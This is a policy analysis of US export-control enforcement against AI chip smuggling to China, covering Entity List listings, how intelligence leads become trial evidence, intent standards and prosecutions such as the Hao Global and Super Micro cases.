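Trade talks can matter more than any of this. In September 2025, BIS wrote that it had consulted Defense, Energy, State and the Treasury and determined that the old treatment of affiliates did not adequately protect national security. Six weeks later, the government suspended the new rule and returned to the old treatment. The White House did not claim that the danger had passed when it announced the suspension, and the trade agreement with China is the most likely explanation. If the government will suspend a whole rule for a trade agreement, it could also hold back the listing of a single Chinese company, which outsiders would be much less likely to notice.

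New listings fell sharply in 2025, which is consistent with this kind of restraint but doesn't prove it. BIS designed the affiliates rule partly to reduce the number of companies it had to list one by one, and staff who expected the rule may have put off individual nominations. Turnover at BIS may also have slowed the work. After the suspension, though, the government had neither the rule's automatic coverage nor the earlier pace of listings.

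The threat of listing remains part of US policy. In the November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security named Entity List designation as one possible consequence for foreign parties involved in evading the new controls. The seven companies it listed later that month, including Megaspeed, are in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, although one is a subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

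### How quickly the committee should act

The argument for listing a shell company quickly is that it may need only a few weeks to get chips to China. If it orders servers in March and ships them in April, a listing in September can stop only later orders. Officials opened their inquiry into Megaspeed in 2024, about two years before BIS listed it. The legal standard allows the committee to act on a significant risk, so it doesn't have to wait until the chips have been shipped. Publishing a name also helps honest sellers, who may otherwise spend weeks checking a customer that the government already distrusts.

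The argument for restraint is that a mistaken listing does serious damage and is hard to correct, because one department's vote can block the correction. An analyst might confuse two companies with similar names, or rely on three reports that all came from the same broker. A company listed in error could lose its suppliers and its bank within days. Since BIS often restricts everything under its jurisdiction, a cloud company suspected of diverting AI chips may also lose access to American software and spare parts. Its suppliers lose the sales, and other foreign customers may decide that buying American equipment is risky.

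Companies have little recourse in court against a listing, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from most of the law that companies use to challenge federal agencies. Esquel, a Hong Kong textile group, sued after the government put one of its subsidiaries on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labor. In 2022, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing.

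Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, had more success challenging a different list, which the Defense Department keeps under another law. In 2021 the department designated Xiaomi a Chinese military company, citing its investments in 5G and artificial intelligence and a Chinese government award to its founder. A federal judge found this evidence inadequate and temporarily blocked the designation, and the department later withdrew it. Judges rarely review the evidence behind Entity List decisions, so a listing based on equally weak evidence could stand for years.

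The harm from a mistaken listing varies by buyer. A company that opened last month and has no known customers has little lawful business to lose, and it can disappear before a long review ends. BIS could therefore send letters to the main server makers as soon as it has specific facts, and then ask the committee for a public listing. An established cloud provider with thousands of customers has far more to lose and is much less likely to disappear, so BIS has time to inspect the data center, question the company and test the intelligence against records from another source before the committee votes.

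## How an intelligence lead becomes evidence in court

The committee that runs the Entity List can act on a classified report and publish one vague sentence about it, but a prosecutor has to convince a jury in open court, where the defense can challenge every document and witness. Intelligence reports rarely withstand those challenges. A report may summarize what an unnamed person heard from somebody else, and the Constitution gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Even an accurate intercept is no use at trial if the agency that collected it won't let anyone explain where it came from. Agents therefore treat the report as a reason to look for other evidence.

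### From a tip to a charge

Suppose an intercepted message identifies a man in Shenzhen as the real buyer of 150 servers that Larkfield Compute, a fictional company, ordered for Malaysia. The intelligence agency gives investigators a short version at a lower classification, known as a tear line, which might name only Larkfield and its bank. The agency usually lets investigators use the tear line as a lead but forbids them to quote it in a warrant application without permission.

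Agents then check with the Export Enforcement Coordination Center that nobody else is investigating Larkfield, and begin collecting records they can show a jury. A bank's suspicious activity report is confidential and can't be an exhibit, but agents can obtain the account records behind it with a grand jury subpoena. To get emails from an American provider, they need a warrant, which requires them to swear to facts showing that the account probably contains evidence of a crime. If all of those facts are classified, agents must first find unclassified ones.

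Evidence abroad is harder to get. An American subpoena generally can't compel a forwarder in Penang, so the Justice Department has to ask Malaysia for help, which can take months. China is unlikely to help at all. Agents may therefore learn about the Chinese side of a deal only by examining the phone or laptop of someone they can reach. In June 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled, in a case against Huawei, that the special rules for border searches justified a seizure without a warrant. *Rethinking Corporate Travel Rules After Device Search Cases* (Hanna and Raymond, 2026) treats the ruling as a warning to companies whose employees carry devices across the border.

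The government's case in Houston against Alan Hao Hsu and two other men includes evidence that a jury could hear without learning whether an intelligence report had pointed agents toward Hsu's company. In February 2025, BIS investigators seized a shipment of circuit boards for AI chips in Atlanta that had incorrect shipping information, according to CyberScoop. That May, an undercover agent watched workers relabel Nvidia chips at a New Jersey warehouse, and agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day (Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*). Hsu and his company had received over $50 million in wire transfers from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*.

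Stopping a shipment at a port secures evidence as well as the chips. While officers hold the goods, they can photograph the labels and serial numbers, and they can seize the goods if they find a violation. An inspection that fails to find the goods or the buyer can be just as useful. In the ALX Solutions case, US officers in Singapore couldn't confirm that a shipment invoiced at $28.5 million had arrived, or find the named buyer at its address (The Sun Malaysia's *Two Chinese nationals charged for illegal Nvidia AI chip exports to China*). An officer can testify about a failed check like this in a way that a secret source cannot.

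Companies that handled the chips also hold relevant records. In December 2026, ABC News' *Nvidia subpoenaed by Justice Department in alleged AI chip smuggling probe* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that prosecutors had subpoenaed Nvidia. A subpoena is a demand for information and does not mean that prosecutors accuse the recipient of anything.

Insiders can explain what the documents mean. Willy Sun, a broker who pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case, must provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). His sentencing is set for September 2027, four months after his co-defendant Wally Liaw is due in court, so Sun has a strong reason to cooperate. Defense lawyers will probably cite that incentive to a jury as a reason to doubt his testimony.

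A complicated case takes years given agents' workloads, according to Gregory Dunlap, the former head of BIS's Los Angeles office. He told Export Compliance Daily that most field offices have 10 to 12 agents covering several states, and that many agents handle about 30 cases at once.

Some investigations may never reach a prosecutor. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported in December that, according to one source, smuggling cases "died inside Commerce" and the department's investigators turned to the FBI. These accusations come from unnamed insiders, but the FBI gives agents another route if their own department blocks a case.

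### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Justice and Commerce Departments set up the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to bring agents and prosecutors together early in a case. A prosecutor who joins at the start can tell agents which records a jury will need and get subpoenas and warrants for them while they still exist.

It is unclear whether the strike force still operates under that name, but the agencies that made it up are still working together on chip cases. The Justice Department credits the Houston investigation to BIS, Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI, with local prosecutors working alongside the National Security Division, and does not list the strike force. The department's October 2026 announcement of charges against Greg Lui, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling* (2026), quotes officials from the FBI, BIS and the Defense Department's criminal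 investigative service.

### What prosecutors must prove

Most chip cases rest on the Export Control Reform Act. To convict someone of an illegal export under the act, prosecutors have to prove four things beyond a reasonable doubt:

- the defendant exported, reexported or transferred the item, or caused someone else to;
- the item needed a license for that destination, user or purpose at the time;
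- there was no license;
- the defendant acted willfully.

The maximum sentence is 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each violation. The act also covers attempts and conspiracies, so prosecutors can charge people even if their servers were never shipped.

Willfulness means knowing that one's conduct is unlawful. The Supreme Court held in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun dealing, that this does not normally require knowing which law one is breaking, and courts have generally applied the same rule to exports. It is enough that Larkfield's director knew it was illegal to send the chips to China without permission, even if the director didn't know that they fall under entry 3A090. An email telling the forwarder to keep China off the paperwork "or the Americans will stop it" would be strong evidence of that knowledge. The false paperwork alone would be weaker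 evidence, because people also hide customers from competitors and tax collectors.

The salesman who sold Larkfield the servers is a harder case. If he failed to notice that the company had no data center, he was careless, which isn't a crime under the act. If he thought the servers were very probably going to China and deliberately avoided finding out, a jury may treat that as knowledge. The evidence that distinguishes the two is often a private message or a colleague's testimony.

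A judge can overturn a guilty verdict if there is too little evidence of what the defendant knew or intended. In August 2026 a federal judge threw out seven economic espionage convictions against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, because there was too little evidence that he intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government (The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*). The judge left his convictions for stealing trade secrets in place. Export law requires a different kind of knowledge from espionage law, but it is similarly hard to prove.

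Prosecutors often add charges that fit the evidence better than the export offense does.

| Offense | What the defendant did | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Export control violation | Willfully broke the export regulations, or tried or conspired to | 20 years |
| Smuggling from the United States | Fraudulently or knowingly exported goods contrary to US law | 10 years |
| False export filing | Knowingly gave false information in an export declaration | 5 years |
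| Money laundering | For example, moved money into or out of the country to promote smuggling | 20 years |

The false-filing charge is the simplest, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the chips needed a license. If Larkfield's exporter knowingly named a forwarder as the final customer, that lie can be a crime by itself. Prosecutors can't use this charge against a reseller who ships from Taiwan to Malaysia and never files a US declaration. The money-laundering charge can apply even if the money came from a lawful business, as long as someone sent it across the US border to promote the smuggling. Hsu pleaded guilty to smuggling, so he faced a maximum of 10 years. The export charge against the ALX defendants has a maximum of 20 years, according to the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*.

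### When the defense asks for secret evidence

The secret report can still affect the case even if prosecutors use public records at trial. Prosecutors must give the defense any important evidence that favors the defendant, including evidence held by other agencies that worked on the prosecution. If the intelligence agency that supplied the tip about Larkfield also has a report that the director expected the servers to stay in Malaysia, that report would undermine the proof of willfulness. The government couldn't withhold it simply because it is classified. Prosecutors must also notify the defendant if they use evidence derived from surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act.

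The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge settle disputes over classified evidence before trial, without changing what a defendant is entitled to. Prosecutors can show the judge a classified document privately and ask to leave parts out, replace it with a summary, or admit the facts it would tend to prove. A defendant who wants to use classified information must give notice, and the judge then holds a hearing, which can be closed, on whether the information is relevant and admissible.

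The judge can accept a substitute only if it leaves the defendant with "substantially the same ability" to make a defense. In the Larkfield case, the government might offer a statement that a US agency had information suggesting the director expected the servers to stay in Malaysia. The jury would hear the fact that helps the defense without learning whether it came from a tapped phone or an employee. But the substitute won't work if the defense needs to know how the source learned the fact, or if only two people could have known it, because the statement could then reveal the source.

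If no substitute for the secret report is adequate and the Attorney General still refuses disclosure, the judge can dismiss the case, dismiss only some charges, or resolve a disputed fact in the defendant's favor. The government may appeal before trial, but if it loses, it must choose between continuing the prosecution and protecting the source. It can sometimes avoid that choice by charging the defendant only with making a false export filing, because the secret report may be irrelevant to that charge. An agency that expects to face the choice has a reason to withhold its tip.

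A dispute in the Houston case over presidential records, not intelligence, shows how far a demand for evidence can reach. President Trump's announcement about H200 sales to China came hours after the Justice Department made the charges public. Lawyers for one of the two remaining defendants argued that records of Trump's dealings with Nvidia and China might help prove their client innocent, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). In June 2026 Judge Kenneth Hoyt ordered prosecutors to produce nonpublic White House material, having indicated that he would dismiss the case if they didn't. His order treated the president as part of the branch prosecuting the defendants.

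The Justice Department replied that the communications were privileged. On June 15 the judge withdrew his demand for White House records in one paragraph of an order that also delayed the trial (Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026)). If the demand had stood, defendants in other chip cases could have asked for the same records.

The announcement gave the defense little legal support. Prosecutors say the alleged shipments took place in 2025, before the policy changed, and that nobody had a license for them. Liz Cannon, who used to supervise export cases at the Justice Department, suggested calling a Commerce licensing officer to explain this to the jury. Jurors may still wonder how dangerous the chips can be if the government now takes a share of the revenue from selling them.

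### A ruling that excluded evidence

Judges can also keep the government's evidence from the jury. On December 1, 2026, EconoTimes reported that the records of five Justice Department chip cases included "one decision excluding key evidence". The five cases include the prosecutions in Tampa, Houston and Los Angeles and the one involving Super Micro. EconoTimes did not identify the case or the evidence, give the judge's reason, or report what happened next. The report has too little detail to show that any of the five cases is in trouble.

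If a judge excludes evidence, the government can appeal before trial or go ahead with what is left. In Ding's case, the judge excluded statements he had made to agents, partly because they had put him in a police vehicle without telling him he could leave, according to Courthouse News. The judge allowed the passwords Ding had given the agents, and a jury later convicted him.

Export cases carry a further risk because agents have to describe complicated regulations accurately when they ask for a warrant. Dunlap said they typically rely on BIS's licensing staff in Washington to tell them whether an item needs a license. In *United States v. Sergey Nefedov* (2026), an Alaska case about exports to Russia, the defense argued in March that an agent had recklessly misstated a rule in a warrant application by adopting someone else's opinion without checking it. The defense asked the judge to exclude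 the evidence. If that argument succeeds in a chip case, one misstatement about a license could keep every message on a seized phone out of evidence. The engineers in BIS's 2027 budget request could help prevent such mistakes.

### Civil penalties

BIS can punish many violations without proving that the exporter knew about them. It only has to show that a violation was more likely than not, and an administrative law judge hears the case instead of a jury. Most companies settle before a hearing, so BIS seldom has to defend its evidence in public. The maximum penalty for each violation is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction, which would be $80 million for a $40 million sale of servers. BIS can also bar a company from dealing in US exports, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

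In July 2025 BIS fined Alpha and Omega Semiconductor, a California chip company, $4.25 million over exports to Huawei. In its order, BIS faulted the company for having reason to know that a violation would occur. The same would be true of Larkfield's salesman if he had seen the warning signs and shipped anyway, even if prosecutors could never prove that he knew he was breaking the law.

A shell company can close before it pays a fine, so prosecution is more of a threat to its organizers than a fine is, if they live in the United States or travel to a country that will extradite them.

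### Whether Congress should relax willfulness

In December 2023, the Republican majority of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Congress to write a new standard for criminal cases. The majority argued in its report that BIS "struggles to get criminal prosecutions" because it has to prove willfulness, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. A lower standard would cover middlemen who deliberately avoid learning where the servers are going. Prosecutors would also have less need for an insider or a private message to show what a defendant was thinking. An intelligence agency may have that kind of evidence but be unable to release it.

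The main reason to keep the willfulness requirement is the penalty of twenty years in prison, which is very long for misreading regulations that BIS can change without notice. Since 2025 the government has announced that it would not enforce one major chip rule, suspended another after six weeks and reversed its presumption against selling H200s to China. If breaking such rules by honest mistake could lead to prison, companies would have less reason to report their own violations, and some would stop selling to legitimate foreign customers.

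The law also covers some of the people the committee was worried about. Deliberately avoiding the truth can count as knowledge, and BIS can fine a seller who was merely careless. In the Houston case, Hsu admitted guilt, and an agent saw workers relabeling chips. Such evidence makes willfulness fairly easy to prove. But prosecutors naturally choose the cases with the strongest proof of intent, so the ones they bring are a poor guide to the ones they turn down. The committee's complaint and the convictions don't show how many otherwise good cases failed only because willfulness couldn't be proved.

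A count of those rejected cases would be the best argument for changing the law. Without one, the case is stronger for keeping willfulness as a requirement for the 20-year offense and using civil penalties more often against sellers who ignore red flags. If those penalties prove too weak, Congress could create a lesser crime, with a much shorter maximum sentence, for people who ship chips despite knowing that diversion is highly probable. Prosecutors would still have to prove where the chips went, and a lower standard of intent would not make it easier to show a jury a secret report.

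## Prosecutions of shell companies and brokers

The Justice Department has brought charges like these against a supposed real estate company in Florida, a nearly empty company in Texas and a server reseller in California. In the Florida case, law enforcement stopped two of four alleged shipments. In the Texas case, agents seized chips while the smuggling was still going on, and the company and its owner have pleaded guilty. The California arrest came 21 months after the alleged smuggling ended.

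### Janford Realtor

Prosecutors allege that Hon Ning Ho and Cham Li used their Tampa company, Janford Realtor, as a front to buy AI chips for China. Janford never took part in a real estate transaction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Ho, Li and a third defendant, Jing Chen, allegedly found the Chinese customers and then placed orders through Janford and another American company, which the indictment doesn't name. A fourth defendant, Brian Raymond, allegedly supplied some of the chips through his Alabama electronics company.

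The defendants allegedly lied about where the chips were going and supported the lie with false paperwork and fake contracts. None of them applied for a license. The chips traveled to China through Malaysia and Thailand.

Prosecutors count four shipments, two of which took 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. The A100 preceded Nvidia's H100 and has about a third of its computing power. Law enforcement stopped the other two shipments, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. If each supercomputer held eight H100s, a common number, the stopped shipments had about as much computing power as the 400 A100s that reached China.

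The defendants received more than $3.89 million in wire transfers from China. That is about $9,700 per A100 if the money paid only for those chips, but some of it may have been for the goods that never arrived.

Prosecutors have not said what first drew attention to Janford. The Defense Department's criminal investigative service, Homeland Security Investigations and BIS investigated the case, and any of them could have received the first lead. The alleged conspiracy began in September 2023, more than a year before the first chips left, and continued until November 2025. The Justice Department didn't date the shipments it stopped. If it numbered the four shipments chronologically, the first interception probably came no earlier than January 2025, about 16 months after the alleged scheme began.

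Agents arrested all four defendants on November 19, 2025. Ho faces 18 counts, Raymond 12, and Li and Chen four each. Prosecutors are also seeking forfeiture of the 50 H200s. It is unclear whether any of the four has since pleaded guilty or stood trial, so the claims about Janford have to be treated as allegations.

### Hao Global

Alan Hao Hsu bought H100s and H200s through Hao Global, his company near Houston. The supplier was in North Carolina, according to *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026). Nicholas Ganjei, the US attorney in Houston, called Hao Global a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources."

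Hsu and others falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. Dennis reports that they labeled the chips "adapter modules" and "computer servers". These labels were vague but plausible, so someone who read only the paperwork would have had little reason to open a box.

The criminal complaint against another man, Fanyue Gong, alleges that straw purchasers, who buy goods for somebody else while posing as the real customer, claimed the chips were for buyers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. The chips went to several American warehouses, where Gong's workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company called SANDKYAN. The export papers then described the chips as generic computer parts. The Justice Department's summary of what Hsu did does not include the relabeling.

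The chips in Hsu's case went to mainland China, Hong Kong and other destinations. Court filings identify the Chinese company that wanted many of them, according to The Wire China.

Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips. Because the Justice Department's figure includes attempts, less than $160 million worth may have arrived, although CyberScoop describes the whole amount as sales to Chinese businesses. The department did not say how many chips were involved. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $160 million would buy between 5,300 and 6,400. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Separately from those transfers, the government seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash during the wider investigation.

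The earliest known government action is the seizure in Atlanta in February 2025, about four months after the exports began. Agents may have discovered the scheme through the incorrect shipping information on those boxes, or they may have already been watching the company and chosen that shipment to search. The smuggling lasted about eight months, until May, when the undercover agent visited the New Jersey warehouse.

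Detaining the goods also produced evidence. Benlin Yuan ran a Virginia technology company owned by a larger one in Beijing. After federal authorities held some of the equipment, Yuan allegedly directed discussions about a story his company could tell to get it back. Prosecutors also accuse him of helping to recruit people to inspect the mislabeled chips for a Hong Kong logistics company, and of agreeing to tell the inspectors not to mention China. If prosecutors can prove these conversations happened, they will have strong evidence of willfulness.

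Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025, but the government didn't announce the pleas until December 8. In the meantime, agents arrested Yuan on November 28 and Gong on December 3. The secrecy probably kept both men from learning that Hsu had pleaded guilty.

The court was due to sentence Hsu on February 18, 2026, but the result is unclear. EconoTimes wrote in December that the five chip cases it reviewed had produced "judgments", which in a federal criminal case normally record a sentence. It didn't say whose they were, but Hsu is a likely candidate because he pleaded guilty more than a year ago. Gong and Yuan pleaded not guilty, and the judge postponed their trial in June 2026.

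### Earthmade Computer

Greg Lui's company, Earthmade Computer, in City of Industry, near Los Angeles, had a plausible business reason to buy servers. Its website offers many machines based on Super Micro hardware and one from Dell, according to *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026). Prosecutors allege that Lui and others used the company to buy restricted servers for China, but they have not said who made the servers.

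The shipping documents allegedly named end users and destinations that US rules permitted. These documents let Earthmade ship the servers to Malaysia and Singapore, on the way to China, without applying to BIS.

The indictment values the smuggled servers at more than $300 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Kovar describes one order in which Lui bought 27 servers for about $7.6 million, or about $281,000 each, and had them shipped from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. At that price, $300 million would buy almost 1,070 servers, which would contain roughly 8,500 chips at eight per server. Between January and October 2024, Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia.

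It is unclear who ended up with the servers. An FBI official said Lui had allegedly sold American technology to the Chinese government. Kovar's account of the indictment describes the buyer of the 27 servers only as based in China, so the buyer could be a private company.

That account includes one clue about detection. Another member of the alleged conspiracy told a Malaysian official that the 27 servers had gone to China. The official may have alerted the United States or been asking questions on its behalf. The FBI also thanked companies for their help, but that help may only have been supplying records after the investigation began.

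The alleged scheme ran from 2023 through 2024. Kovar's account doesn't mention any intercepted shipments. A grand jury indicted Lui on September 29, 2026, and agents arrested him two days later. He is charged with conspiring to violate the export laws, smuggling, and conspiring to launder money. He was due to be arraigned in early October, but his plea is not publicly known.

### Other chip cases

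The Justice Department has brought at least three other cases over AI chips. In the ALX Solutions case, defendants Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang allegedly sent tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips to China, some through Malaysia and Singapore, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese Nationals Used US Firm to Illegally Export Chip Tech to China* (2025). Prosecutors charged Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English with conspiring to buy servers and send them to China through a Thai company, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. 3DTested reported that the alleged plan covered more than 1,000 servers worth over $170 million. The Super Micro case involves far more money. The broker Willy Sun has pleaded guilty, and Super Micro's co-founder Wally Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty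 to sending AI servers to China*).

### Scale and speed

| | Janford Realtor | Hao Global | Earthmade Computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | Real estate company with no property deals | Company with almost no assets | Server reseller |
| False information | Destination, contracts | Contents, recipients | End users, destinations |
| Route to China | Malaysia and Thailand | From US warehouses, some through Hong Kong | Malaysia and Singapore |
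| Quantity | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 machines and 50 H200s stopped | Perhaps 5,300 to 6,400 chips, including attempts | Perhaps 8,500 chips |
| Value of goods | Not published | At least $160 million, including attempts | More than $300 million |
| Known payments | $3.89 million from China | $50 million from China | $176 million from Malaysia |
| Period | September 2023 to November 2025 | October 2024 to May 2025 | 2023 to 2024 |
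| First known intervention | Interception, probably in 2025 | Seizure after about four months | Arrest 21 months after the end |
| Original lead | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Status in December 2026 | Four people charged; outcome unclear | Owner and company guilty; two others deny the charges | Owner charged; plea unclear |

The chip numbers for Hao Global and Earthmade are estimates from prices, and the payments are minimums.

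The length of a scheme is a poor guide to how much it moved. Hao Global exported or tried to export an average of about $20 million in goods a month. At that rate, it handled as much in six days as the Janford defendants received from China during their entire alleged conspiracy. Noticing a company like Hao Global a few months late can therefore matter more than missing a small one for two years. Janford is still important because its owners allegedly bought restricted chips through a company whose name should have made sellers suspicious.

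Dennis adds these three cases to the Super Micro case and gets a total of about $974 million in diverted chips and servers. This total is rough because it includes Hao Global's attempted exports, some of which agents stopped, and counts Janford by its wire transfers instead of the value of its chips.

Bank transfers also give an incomplete picture. In the Houston case, the known wires from China total about a third of the goods' value. In the Earthmade case, the known payments came from Malaysia, so an analyst who searched only for money from China would have missed all $176 million.

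### What the records leave out about detection

Public records show how agents gathered some of the evidence, but not why they started investigating. An indictment has to describe a crime, and prosecutors gain nothing by including who reported it. They also have good reason to omit the source if the first lead came from an intelligence agency, an informant or a bank's confidential report.

The lists of investigating agencies don't show where the leads came from. The FBI's counterintelligence staff took part in the Houston and Earthmade cases, which would fit a lead from intelligence, but the FBI also receives tips from companies and joins cases that other agencies started. BIS worked on all three cases. It may have found the buyers in its own data, or another agency may have asked for its help with the license rules.

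A guilty plea can also keep the lead secret, because it ends a case before agents testify. Hsu's lawyers never questioned a BIS agent in front of a jury about why officers opened the boxes in Atlanta. Lawyers for Gong and Yuan may question agents about the lead in their case if it goes to trial, although the judge could limit questions about a confidential source.

The three cases therefore can't show whether BIS needed more intelligence to find these buyers or only needed to act sooner on what it had. More analysts would have helped if a bank reported Janford's transfers in 2023 and nobody read the report, but if no report existed, BIS would have needed another source. Court records also leave out leads that never became cases.

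In the Earthmade case, the shipping companies paid an average of more than $17 million a month in 2024. A report that year about the payments, or about what happened to the servers in Malaysia, could have led to an inspection before later shipments left. By the time of the indictment, the United States could still punish the people involved, but it had probably lost any chance of recovering the servers.

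### What an honest seller could have seen

The clearest warning was Janford's name, which showed that a real estate company was ordering AI chips. Janford had never sold a property, but a seller didn't need to know that to be suspicious, because even an active real estate agency has no use for 50 H200s. Some suppliers may never have seen the name, though, if they dealt only with the other company the defendants allegedly used or sold to Raymond's electronics firm, which would have looked like a normal buyer.

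The transfers from China would have been much harder for a seller to notice. If the money reached Janford's account first, the seller saw only a payment from an American company. Janford's bank could see where the money came from, but foreigners buy homes in Florida, so wires from China to a supposed real estate company might have seemed routine. Large payments from that company to computer suppliers would have been stranger, and the bank was best placed to notice both the wires and the payments.

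Hao Global's lack of assets was easier to discover. A supplier could have asked for the company's accounts, the name of the final customer and the address where the chips would be installed. But it might have had little commercial reason to ask, because a seller who is paid in advance can make a profit without checking the buyer's finances, as it would before offering credit.

A delivery address in the United States also makes a sale look safer than it is. The straw purchasers in the Houston case allegedly told sellers that some chips were for American customers, and a sale inside the country requires no export declaration. The seller might never see the later papers that called the chips "adapter modules" or generic parts. The freight company and customs officers could see those papers, but would not normally have the original invoice to compare them with.

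The SANDKYAN labels couldn't have alerted the chip sellers, because workers allegedly added them after the sale. A customs officer could have looked up the brand and found no such manufacturer, or opened a box and recognized Nvidia's hardware, but would first have needed a reason to pick that shipment.

In the Earthmade case, a supplier would have seen a computer reseller ordering computers, so the size of the orders was the more useful sign. When Kovar called the company after the arrest, he reached a recorded greeting with a man's voice saying "Greg". Many legitimate small firms have similar greetings, but few order $7.6 million worth of servers at once. A supplier that made the same call before shipping would have had good reason to ask for the final customer's name and contact that customer directly.

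The payments from the two shipping companies were a stronger warning, because a freight business has no obvious need for hundreds of AI servers. An honest reseller would have asked who was really buying, but prosecutors say Earthmade was part of the scheme. The manufacturer would have seen only Earthmade's own payments, so Earthmade's bank was the only American company outside the alleged conspiracy that was likely to know about the Malaysian money.

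Raymond presents the same problem. Prosecutors accuse him of knowingly supplying chips to Janford, and a company that hopes to profit from smuggling won't report its own customer. To catch such a company, its supplier would have to check who receives the goods after resale. That check can also fail if the people responsible for it are involved in the smuggling, as prosecutors allege of Super Micro's co-founder.

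## The Super Micro case

Prosecutors allege that the smugglers had help from inside the server maker Super Micro Computer. On March 19, 2026, a federal court in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people from the company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer." Sun has since pleaded guilty. Liaw denies the charges and Chang has not appeared in court, so the claims about them that follow are allegations.

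The buyer was a company in Southeast Asia that the indictment calls only "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly directed its executives to order servers as if for the company's own use, according to *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, sent them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and shipped them to China. US export filings track goods only to the first foreign destination, which in this case may often have been Super Micro's own facilities in Taiwan.

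### The $2.5 billion and the $510 million

Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and they allege that at least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. News reports often present the larger figure as the value of the smuggled goods, but prosecutors have not said that all of the servers went to China. If the allegations are right, the total that reached China was probably well above $510 million, because the scheme ran for much longer than three weeks.

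Purchases in those three weeks equalled nearly five months of purchases at the two-year average. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, quotes a text message from the indictment that likely explains the rush. In January 2025, with the AI Diffusion Rule due to apply from that May, Liaw texted a Company-1 executive: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" The rush would have shown up in sales records, but honest foreign customers had the same reason to hurry.

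The growth in Company-1's purchases was a clearer sign. In the fiscal year ending June 2024, Company-1 spent $99.7 million with Super Micro and was its 11th-largest customer. At least $2.4 billion of the purchases must therefore have come in the following 18 months. That is more than $130 million a month, up from about $8 million.

### Four checks

Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growth, put shipments to Company-1 on hold and started audits, according to Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The table shows what happened to each check.

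| When | Who checked | What they saw | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| As orders grew | Super Micro's compliance team | Enough to stop shipments | Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted |
| Late 2024 | A Super Micro auditor | Findings not public | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor |
| August 2025 | Super Micro's compliance team | 2,107 units in three warehouses | The units included non-working replicas, and the real servers were already in China |
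| December 2025 | A BIS officer | Boxes with the manufacturer's labels | Sun and another broker had put the labels on replicas |

The August audit was supposed to be the stricter one. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 people to prepare the warehouses, with forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus to the hotel. Afterward Sun texted Liaw that the audit had gone smoothly and covered 2,107 units. "That's spectacular!" Liaw replied, and he placed new orders days later. EconoTimes attributes the count to the compliance team, but the indictment says a compliance employee was away from the site during the audit, at entertainment Company-1 paid for, so it is unclear how much of the counting Super Micro's own staff did.

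BIS then sent an officer for a post-shipment verification. On December 18, surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the other broker using a hair dryer to remove serial number stickers and attach them to replicas and their boxes. Some of the replicas had been in the warehouse in August. During the inspection, Sun allegedly called himself Michael, claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and answered the officer's questions.

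Prosecutors describe this as an attempt to pass the inspection, but they have not said whether it deceived the officer. The failure of the August audit is better documented, because Super Micro kept taking orders afterward.

### What exposed the deception

The public evidence consists mainly of the camera footage and the defendants' messages. Prosecutors say the defendants used encrypted apps to discuss how many servers to order, where in China to send them and how to hide the scheme from the compliance team. Prosecutors have not explained how investigators obtained the footage or the messages, or which they obtained first.

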